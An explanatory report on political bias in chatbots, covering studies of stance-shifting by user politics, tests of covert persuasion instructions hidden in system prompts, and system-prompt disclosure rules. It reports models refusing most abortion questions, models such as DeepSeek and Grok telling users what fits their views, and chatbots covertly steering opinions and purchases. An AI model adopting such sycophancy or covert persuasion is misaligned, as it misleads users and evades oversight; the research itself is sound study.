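Timoneda's September 2026 study is the best evidence on how a model's treatment of users varies with their politics. Each scripted user sent seven messages before asking a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", then pressed twice for a straight answer. The study included 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and type of user. Two AI judges counted any answer that took no position as a refusal and scored the stance of the others. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10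 (legal in all cases).

| Model | Abortion answers refused | Average stance, lowest to highest by type of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate overall |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No positions taken |

When DeepSeek answered, it told strongly conservative users that abortion should be illegal and everyone else that it should mostly be legal. Scoring its refusals as 5 would make it look moderate despite these answers. GPT answered nearly everyone and moved towards the user's view, telling strong liberals firmly that abortion should be legal and offering strong conservatives something close to a compromise.

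The figures for the models that usually refused are uncertain. Claude's are based on 65 answers and Grok's on 122, and the users who got an answer may differ from those who did not. When Timoneda filled in the missing answers in whatever way would most weaken the pattern, only GPT's tendency to follow the user on abortion remained.

All six models readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to take sides. Timoneda treats this restraint as company policy. It may be, but training can also make a model cautious on sensitive subjects without anyone having specified that caution in detail.

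Most models did not change their answers on settled questions to suit the user. All of them condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On a climate change scale where 10 stood for the scientific consensus, Grok averaged 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.78 for strong sceptics. In roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics, Grok said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Gemma took a position with sceptics only about half the time, but when it did, it kept to the science. Grok was also the only model whose answers on gun control followed what the user had said about abortion.

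Timoneda reached GPT, Claude and Grok through their APIs and ran the other three models locally, sending each one the conversation so far, so the prompts of the consumer apps can't explain these results. Gemma ran locally, which left Google no server on which to add a hidden prompt or filter. Its refusals on all 900 abortion answers must therefore come almost entirely from training. This reasoning doesn't apply to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which is a different model with other layers around it.

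### What changed between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda compared conversations with Grok 4.3 from July with saved Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 that used the same abortion scripts. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed a second time. It then took one with 56 percent of strongly liberal users, 68 percent of moderately liberal users, and far fewer conservatives. Its stance leaned toward the user's side, whether liberal or conservative, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives.

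Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often. By the second time users pressed it, it was taking a position with 62 percent of moderate conservatives. Its answers still moved towards the views of conservative users, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong conservatives. They no longer moved towards the views of liberals, for whom they averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 at the three stages of questioning.

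A single bias score would have hidden most of this. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, which looks like a small change.

The change fits Musk's stated wish for a less progressive chatbot, but Timoneda cautions that the cause can't be seen from outside. xAI may have intended the change, or it may be a side effect of training for some other purpose. Because both sets of conversations came through the API, an edit to the Grok app's prompt is an unlikely explanation, though an edit to the text that xAI adds to API requests could explain the change. The comparison also relied on a single AI judge.

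### Two tests that disagree about OpenAI

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to six models. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder identifies that model as GPT-5.5 and reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro had the second-highest share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, at 70 percent. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time.

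The Post used the API with its own system prompt, which limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, banned the first person and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. None of these instructions is political, but they could easily affect political balance, because 30 words leave room for barely one argument and the word "essay" may suggest making a case. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

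The word limit probably explains much of the 80 percent, but it can't explain all of the difference between models, since Gemini fitted both sides into the same space. One-sided answers are also hard to interpret on some of the questions. When asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. It is not obvious that a balanced chatbot should offer one, or that most conservatives would recognise the argument as theirs.

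The most surprising result came from Gab's chatbot, Arya, which gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones in the Post's test. Gab advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, and the chatbot's extracted prompt once listed far-right beliefs. One explanation is that Arya's conservative positions come mainly from a prompt that the Post's test did not include, and that the underlying model has quite different tendencies. Asking the Arya app the same questions would test this.

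*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Swedish election in September 2026, reached a different conclusion about OpenAI. It combined 107 policy proposals from popular Swedish voter guides, such as introducing an aviation tax, with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), for a total of 24,717 requests. Six models answered every request in Swedish, producing 148,302 texts.

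In this study, OpenAI's model wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others did. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another, while Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. When asked to argue for one side, the models largely complied.

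Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the models as examined "in isolation", without a user's history. This does not establish whether the requests included a system prompt. Bruinsma and colleagues caution that such patterns may reflect system instructions, safety policies or training, and should not be taken as a model's ideology.

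OpenAI was the most one-sided company in one test and the most neutral in the other. The Post asked for 30 words in English about American disputes, while the Swedish team asked a different OpenAI model for essays, memos and posts about Swedish ones. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Grok is equally hard to classify. It gave the Post more wholly left-leaning answers than wholly right-leaning ones, but four months later a newer version, with search enabled, chose Republicans when Convovo tested it.

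### Telling the causes apart

None of these studies set out to measure a system prompt, and their set-ups leave different explanations open.

| Study | Access | System prompt | What could explain the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convovo | API, with web search | None from the researchers; unseen extra text for Grok | Training, search, the unseen text |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | ChatGPT app | OpenAI's, unpublished | Memory, for the difference between settings |
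| Timoneda | API for three models, local for three | None of the apps' prompts | Training; for the API models, also hidden text or filters |
| Schaul | API | The Post's five sentences on style | Training, the word limit |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Models without user history | Unclear from the university's account | Training, instructions, safety policies |

Running the same model with and without a prompt isolates the prompt's effect, as in the controlled studies, and can also help identify a filter. If the ChatGPT app refuses to name a candidate, and the same model answers through the API but refuses once the tester adds the app's prompt, then the prompt is enough to cause the refusal. If the model still answers with the prompt added, something else in the app causes the refusal, such as a filter or a differently trained version of the model. An outside tester of ChatGPT would have to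 rely on an extracted copy of the prompt.

Running a downloadable model on one's own computer removes the vendor's text and filters. The tester still has to check the exact input, because some models come with a template that inserts a default system prompt when the user supplies none.

A tester could check the effect of search by saving the pages that Grok retrieved for each race and giving them to GPT, and vice versa. This would be better than turning search off, as Parikh did, because a model without search may refuse to answer and so not reveal its stance. If GPT began to choose Republicans after reading Grok's pages, the sources would matter a great deal. If it still chose Democrats, its training would be the more likely cause. The test would not explain Grok's choice of search terms, which training or hidden instructions could also influence.

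Even a well-controlled experiment may not fully separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, because a prompt can affect one model more than another. Suppose a company replaces both its model and its prompt, and the chatbot's average answer on the voting age moves from 3 to 8 on a scale where 10 is firm opposition to letting 16-year-olds vote. The company then tests all four combinations of old and new model and prompt.

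| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 | 4 |
| New model | 5 | 8 |

The total shift is 8 − 3 = 5 points. If the company had changed the model first, the model would account for 5 − 3 = 2 points and the prompt for 8 − 5 = 3. If it had changed the prompt first, the prompt would account for 4 − 3 = 1 point and the model for 8 − 4 = 4. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new prompt has more effect on the new model than on the old one, so the prompt's contribution can only be put at between 1 and 3 of the 5 points.

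The top-left and bottom-right figures alone would not be enough to calculate even that range. Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 has only those two figures, one for the old model with whatever text xAI was adding in February and one for the new model with whatever text it was adding in July. Outsiders cannot measure the other two because Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

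## Whether covert instructions change users' views

A system prompt can slant a chatbot's answers without changing what its users think. Until late 2026, most evidence on AI persuasion came from experiments in which people discussed a set political question with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead hid a political instruction in the system prompt of a working chatbot, which is closer to what a company could do in secret. Eight weeks of everyday use barely changed users' opinions, while one openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect.

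### The hidden instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot app, with web search, voice input and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and paid them to use it. After a four-week settling-in period, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups:

- 1,422 people used the chatbot with the hidden instruction from 5 August to 28 September 2026.
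- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used it without the instruction, but the final survey included a conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The hidden instruction always told the model to argue against the user's existing view. If a conversation touched on matters such as jobs, taxes or automation, the model was to "weave in one or two sentences" for its assigned side, at most once per conversation and only where the point fitted naturally.

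Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) to give the instruction a good chance of changing users' views. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about work or money. AI developers have also shown interest in the policy, so one of them might want to promote it.

Even so, conversations seldom gave the chatbot a chance to raise UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested questions about money to its home page. They made these changes for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen a mention. Without the changes, reaching that level would have taken about 11 more weeks. Only 44 percent had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, partly because its arguments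 against UBI often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

### How far opinions moved

In the final survey, users answered three questions about UBI on five-point scales. The researchers also treated the question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot proposal.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
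| 95 percent confidence interval | Just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Average shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on the imaginary ballot | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The standard deviation, or spread, of people's answers was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. If 100 people were lined up from the strongest opponent of UBI to the strongest supporter, and their views followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move someone in the middle past about one other person. A shift of 0.36 would move them past about 14.

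The confidence interval for covert persuasion starts just below zero, and the effect is barely statistically significant on a preregistered one-sided test. The upper end is more informative, because even 0.069, the largest effect reasonably compatible with the data, is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Weekly surveys over the eight weeks detected no effect and no clear sign that one was building up.

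### Why the hidden instruction did so little

The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the result. People in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that figure gives an estimated effect of 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.136) on the people whom the instruction reached. The open conversation was still about five times as effective.

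The arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition didn't make up for this. Users whose earlier chats suggested many openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users with few, but their opinions didn't change any more.

Any effect may have faded quickly. The average shift was 0.099 among people who had given the chatbot a chance to act on its covert instructions in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the previous week. These groups depend on how people used the app, not on random assignment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

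A side experiment shows that the same app could change opinions when people discussed the subject at length. In July, before the UBI test began, Velez and colleagues paid users to talk to the chatbot about social media. For a randomly chosen half, the model had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, search for favourable evidence, and not mention harms unless the user did. For the other half, the instruction was to give a balanced account. Afterwards, the first group's attitudes were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's (interval 0.095 to 0.240). The difference fell to 0.101 after three weeks and to 0.03 by nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

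This experiment was not preregistered, and its prompt allowed much fuller advocacy than the two sentences permitted on UBI. Still, its results make it hard to argue that covert instructions fail because users see through them or because the models argue badly. The instruction worked when users and the model discussed the issue, but in the UBI test they usually didn't discuss it, or did so only in passing.

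A company could respond by having its chatbot raise the subject more often, but it would risk being caught. Users noticed Grok's unprompted replies about South Africa within hours. Even with the restrained UBI instruction, the covert group rated the app as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the unmodified chatbot did, by about 0.13 standard deviations on each question. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages.

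### What the survey experiments measured

The open conversation in this study closely resembles the experiments that caused alarm in 2025. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The paper reports 76,977 participants, while *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives more than 42,000, perhaps because some people took part more than once.

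The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that a chatbot optimised in every way they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

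In these experiments, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The same instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For example, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris two months before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Participants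 knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (*Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, Nature Asia, 2025), so the study provides little evidence about covert influence.

These results fit the field experiment better than the headlines suggest. A shift of 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 is roughly equivalent to 12 points out of 100, close to the 15.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who disagreed at the start. The covert instruction's 0.05 would be only about 1 point. Velez and colleagues reproduced both the large effect and the small one with people from the same pool, so an unusually stubborn sample cannot explain the small one.

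Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey, and Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A chatbot company already has an audience, but most of those people come to ask about something other than politics.

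### People who ask about politics themselves

The field experiment tested one kind of instruction on one issue, and in some respects it probably overstates what a company could achieve. Velez and colleagues paid users $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and the app steered them towards economic topics. On a more familiar and divisive issue, opinions would be harder to change, and fewer conversations would give the chatbot an opening to influence them. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations on the app and abortion in 0.04 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems.

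In other respects the experiment may understate the risk. A less cautious company could allow more than one mention per conversation or train its model to persuade, and it would have years instead of eight weeks. Unlike these participants, users of a commercial chatbot also haven't been warned that they might encounter persuasive information.

The most important gap between the test and real system prompts is that the hidden instruction told the model to insert an argument into conversations about other things. Most political instructions found in real system prompts, such as rules to distrust newspapers or leave out critical sources, take effect when a user asks a political question. The user has then chosen the subject and wants an answer. The social media prompt did control sources and leave out harms, but the researchers had told people what to discuss, and the test can't separate the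 effect of the omissions from the effect of the arguments.

Two other studies come closer to this situation. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Hidden text made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. About 81 percent of users began by asking what the subject was, much as they would with a search engine. Opinions generally moved towards the hidden slant, even among supporters of the other party, and people who noticed the bias were not clearly less affected. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved people in that direction. The study was small and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very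 weak model by today's standards.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People who read a summary moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards its position, compared with people who saw none. This effect, from one short text, is seven times that of covert instructions on views of UBI. However, the researchers chose the topics and gave everyone the page, so the result again applies to people who were certain to see the message.

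*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that chatbots could steer shoppers towards sponsored products, mostly without the shoppers noticing. Voters who ask a chatbot which candidate to choose are in a similar position because they also have a decision to make, although party loyalty is usually stronger than brand loyalty.

Such voters are a small share of users. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But at that rate, 100 million conversations would include about 10,000 such requests. No field experiment has yet measured how a covert slant affects the people who make them.

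### Adding up a very small effect

A tiny average effect can look alarming when multiplied by a large user base. If a chatbot had 100 million users who vote, and a hidden instruction shifted them by the 1 percentage point found on the imaginary ballot, the shift would amount to 1 million votes.

The estimate behind that figure has a confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the same calculation gives anything from 1.6 million votes in the wrong direction to 3.7 million in the intended one.

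The million votes would also be split between the two sides, because the chatbot argued against each user's own view. It opposed UBI with 64 percent of the covert group and supported it with 36 percent. If both sides moved equally, 640,000 people would turn against UBI and 360,000 towards it, a net change of 280,000 against UBI. A company that wanted to promote UBI would have its chatbot argue for it with everyone, but could win new votes only from people who did not already support it, which on the same assumptions means 360,000 at most. The real split may be different, since opponents of UBI seemed to move further than supporters did (0.057 against 0.022 standard deviations).

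Multiplication is also valid only if the effect would be the same on another issue and among unpaid users, and would last until polling day. In a presidential election, most of the extra votes would be cast in states where the result was not close.

A small effect can still do harm. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than 1 percentage point, and campaigns still pay for it because some races are closer than that. A covert instruction costs the company almost nothing and, unlike an advertisement, is hidden from voters and from opponents who could otherwise respond.

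## What companies should disclose about their prompts

Disclosure is a remedy for hidden political instructions, but its effectiveness depends greatly on what a company publishes and how. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts when the chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025.

### What six companies publish

The table covers consumer chatbots. Here, "behaviour policy" means a detailed public account of how the model should answer, as opposed to rules for its users.

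| Company | Published prompt | Dated changes | Tool instructions and reminders | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, one version for each current model | Yes | No; it names its reminders but withholds their wording | Yes, a "constitution" for Claude |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | Yes, the Model Spec |
| Google | No | No | No | Brief guidelines for the Gemini app |
| xAI | From May to November 2025 | Yes, for those months | In part | None known |
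| Meta | No, only a suggested template for developers | No | No | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | None known |

Some of these companies are more open about their coding tools than their chatbots. OpenAI's Codex is open source, so anyone can read its instructions. Willison noticed that the instructions for GPT-5.5 included an order not to mention goblins, trolls or pigeons unless they were relevant. The public code also contains text that Codex adds automatically at the end of a turn. Users cannot read whatever rules ChatGPT has about elections. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts, but it withholds the text that its chat app adds automatically and keeps the code of Claude Code closed.

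DeepSeek has also been more open in the past. Its public notes for R1, a model from early 2025, included the templates its app used for web search and uploaded files.

A policy and a prompt are most useful together. ChatGPT's users have only the first, and Grok's users in 2025 had only the second.

### How much each kind of disclosure would have helped

A general policy is the weakest form of disclosure, though it gives critics a standard to hold the company to. If xAI had promised, as OpenAI has, not to slant its own chatbot through system messages, the February 2025 order to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump would have clearly broken that promise. But the promise would not have exposed the order, and it might not have prevented it. xAI says the South Africa edit in May broke existing company policy.

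Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for such lines. It would have exposed Gab's list of beliefs without anyone having to extract it. It would have made less difference in February, because a user got Grok to reveal the line within about a week of Grok 3's release. It would not have revealed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, because no line instructed the model to make them.

A dated change log with reasons would make it somewhat harder to change a prompt without justification. Neumann and colleagues propose that companies record what changed, when, why and on whose authority, along with the expected effects and a plan for reversing the change. Such a log might have stopped the employee who, according to xAI, added the February line without asking anyone, because it is hard to think of an acceptable reason the employee could have given. Reasons would also help readers of Anthropic's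 archive, which shows that the company changed its election rules twice in the autumn of 2026 but not why.

A log helps only with the text it covers. The lines that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts reached Grok through other code and never appeared in the public repository. A log of every inserted instruction would include such text, along with search rules, reminders and anything the company adds to API requests. It would also answer smaller questions, such as what was in the 1,240 unexplained tokens that Grok received in Convovo's election test. When Willison discovered GPT-5's hidden API text, he wrote that he wanted to know "everything that is being fed into the model" and would mind a hidden prompt much less if he knew its contents.

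Even with that rule, someone updating the repository by hand might have left out the July lines, because xAI apparently didn't mean to send them. Automatic publication would solve this problem, because the software that assembles the deployed prompt would also post a copy, with labels in place of users' personal details. The lines would then have appeared at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and a reader might have spotted them before the worst posts the next day.

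In May, Grok's strange replies exposed the South Africa edit within hours, even without an automatically published copy of the prompt. Such a copy would have shown the edit's wording and whether it was still live a day later, when Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. It would not have prevented the edit, because the text would have become public only when it took effect. A company could reduce that problem by publishing political edits a day before they take effect, with an exception for emergencies.

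Readers of an automatic feed still have to trust that it is complete. An outside auditor could compare the feed with a sample of requests from the company's logs and check who can edit the prompt. Checking editing rights might have prevented the May incident, because the February edit had revealed the weakness almost three months earlier.

Auditors could also test the chatbot's answers, since models don't always follow their prompts. Of the measures here, only testing before release would have had a good chance of catching Grok 4's searches for Musk's views. A yearly audit would be far too slow to catch a sudden edit.

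Automatically publishing every inserted instruction would probably bring the largest benefit for its cost. Audits are more expensive and are most useful for what readers of the published instructions can't see.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of their system prompts private. Neumann and colleagues mention protecting a company's own methods and stopping users from working around safety rules.

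The security argument is strongest for text that forms part of a safeguard. For example, Anthropic adds one of its reminders to the end of the user's message, so someone who knew the exact wording could try to write a convincing fake. The argument is weaker for a prompt as a whole, because volunteers already extract most companies' prompts, and a determined attacker is more likely than an ordinary user to find those copies.

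Companies also have reason to worry that rivals will copy their prompts. A prompt can be most of a product, as with ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI built from custom instructions it wrote with teachers. But Willison got that prompt by asking for it, and a rival could do the same. And a rule about how to describe the parties in an election has little commercial value.

Publishing prompts could also help people manipulate a chatbot. If a campaign knew that a model was instructed to rely on local newspapers, it could set up websites that looked like them. A company could deal with this by publishing the principle, such as a preference for official statistics, and withholding the list of trusted sites.

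Business customers have their own secrets. A bank's prompt might mention a product it hasn't launched or the terms of a contract.

Partial redaction can handle most of these cases, provided the company marks each gap, states what kind of text is missing and gives an auditor the full version. The company should never redact instructions about politics, named people or sources. A broad exemption for "tool instructions" would be dangerous, because the instruction to protect Musk and Trump was in the part of Grok's prompt about search results.

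A company could also prove later that it hadn't rewritten the hidden parts. For each deployed prompt, it would calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the text does. It would publish the hash immediately and give the full prompt to the auditor. If a dispute arose later, the auditor could recalculate the hash from the prompt and compare it with the published one. A match wouldn't prove that the live product used that text, so the auditor would still need the logs.

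### Businesses that build on another company's model

When a business builds a chatbot on another company's model, a single published prompt would show only part of the chatbot's instructions. OpenAI allows such a business to give its chatbot a political point of view. This is reasonable for a party's campaign assistant, because its users know which side it is on. A news site would be misleading its readers if it gave its chatbot the same instruction but presented the chatbot as neutral.

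Still, not every such business should have to publish its prompts in full. Of the 1,309 prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected, 1,107 came from chatbots configured for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. Publishing a change log for a German tutor would do little good. A small business could instead name the model it uses and publish the exact wording of any instruction to take a political position or to favour or exclude sources. Chatbots that give news or voting advice to large audiences should meet the same standard as the big consumer apps.

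The model's developer must also disclose its own layer, because a business can't vouch for text it can't see. Neumann and colleagues suggest "prompt cards", short documents that cover every layer of a product and that companies update quickly. They also suggest records that trace each instruction to the organisation that added it. If a voting-advice chatbot started to favour one party, such records would show whether its operator or the model's developer had changed the instructions.

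### What users want to know

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues examined what system prompts contain and what users want to know about them. They collected prompts in July 2025 from companies' official pages and popular GitHub collections, and sorted the instructions into seven topics: the model's role, abilities, style, safety and law, technical operation, values, and the quality of answers. Politics was not a separate topic. Instructions about objectivity came under values, and those about reliable information came under quality.

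Only 32 of the 1,309 prompts came from official sources, so the collection is a better guide to what people generally write in system prompts than to the prompts deployed in the major chatbots.

The researchers also surveyed 109 users. About 68 percent definitely wanted transparency about system prompts, 21 percent wanted it in some situations and 11 percent didn't want it. The paper's headline figure of 89 percent combines the first two groups. Participants were most concerned about the risk of biased worldviews. One wrote that on subjects such as politics they would be curious to know "if ideological shaping was occurring".

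About 73 percent of participants considered security risks a valid argument against publishing system prompts, 57 percent misuse and 40 percent "political weaponisation". Preferences on format were divided, with 27 percent choosing the complete prompt, the most popular option, and 23 percent a summary. Participants tended to prefer a summary when starting a new chat and the complete text in the settings. About 55 percent wanted information when the system was updated, which supports a change log that notifies users. While 79 percent wanted some influence over the prompt, only 8 percent wanted to edit it without restrictions.

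The sample was small, English-speaking and unusually familiar with AI. More than three-quarters of participants used AI at least several times a week, and only 12 percent had no idea that system prompts existed. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way on the 68 percent figure. Participants had also just read examples of prompts and considered a list of risks, which may have increased their interest.

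The survey measured what people said they wanted, not what they would do. Probably few of them would open a prompt of several thousand words, and fewer would notice one slanted line in it. Publishing prompts still helps people who don't read them. A handful of programmers and journalists found most of the lines discussed in earlier sections, and millions of users benefited.

### US rules for chatbots sold to the government

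US federal rules on government purchasing mention system prompts. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An instruction to favour one party would break this rule if it were secret, but might not if it were displayed to users.

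The order allows vendors to be transparent about such judgements "through disclosure of the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because of the "or", a vendor can apparently hand over its test results and keep the prompt private. The order creates no duty towards people who use ChatGPT or Grok at home.

The budget office's guidance gives prompts a smaller role. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), lists four things agencies must request from every vendor: an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a system card, resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. System prompts appear only in a longer, optional list for agencies that want more assurance. Vought suggests chatbots for the public may need the extra documents. Under the optional list,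 agencies can also ask vendors that did not build the model about any prompts, filters or extra training they added.

This guidance has two weaknesses. First, Vought lists system prompts under training activities, although a vendor can rewrite its prompt the day after submitting it. He says agencies should consider asking for updated documents when a vendor adds features, but he doesn't require vendors to report each edit. Second, the documents go to the agency, which doesn't have to show them to the employees or citizens who use the chatbot. That fits poorly with the order's reference to the end user.

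Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory policy for its contracts. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, would be stricter. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare the June 2026 draft with the March version. The requirement that contractors make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles has become a requirement to "ensure" that the model follows them. The new draft also names system prompts and retrieval sources among the ways a contractor might introduce a slant. Contractors would have to report a change that may materially increase bias within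 seven days of identifying it, so a harmful edit could go unreported until someone recognised it as harmful.

The draft does not guarantee that the government would see the prompt. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties, and a vendor could try to claim its prompt as one. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) was a request for comments, open until 3 August, so the clause was not binding at that stage.

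### What European law covers

European law gives regulators some access to system prompts but doesn't require companies to publish them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on their models. The Act's lists of what these materials must contain don't mention system prompts. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but doesn't require them to disclose the system's instructions.

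The Act also bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That ban would be hard to apply to a slant with an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A chatbot intended to influence votes would qualify and face stricter duties once those take effect, but a general assistant with one slanted line in its prompt probably would not.

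The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers show they comply with the Act, is more specific. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models should tell the EU's AI Office how they intend each model to behave and include the system prompt. The chapter covers harmful manipulation, so political steering could be relevant. But the report goes to officials, and one prompt per model would miss the many versions an app may use. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, while xAI signed only this chapter.

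The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies to some chatbots through the platforms that host them. The largest platforms, including X, must assess the risks they pose to elections, undergo yearly independent audits and explain their algorithms to the European Commission on request. The Commission could therefore ask about the instructions behind Grok's replies on X. The law also requires platforms to publish the main criteria their recommendation systems use. This would be a good model for disclosing prompts, although it is doubtful whether a chatbot's answer counts as a recommendation under the current rule.

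### The audits due from December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. The companies also agreed to outside assessments and to reviews by an independent board committee. The government announced no means of enforcing the commitments.

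The companies later agreed to deadlines of 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They set no date for the auditors to finish.

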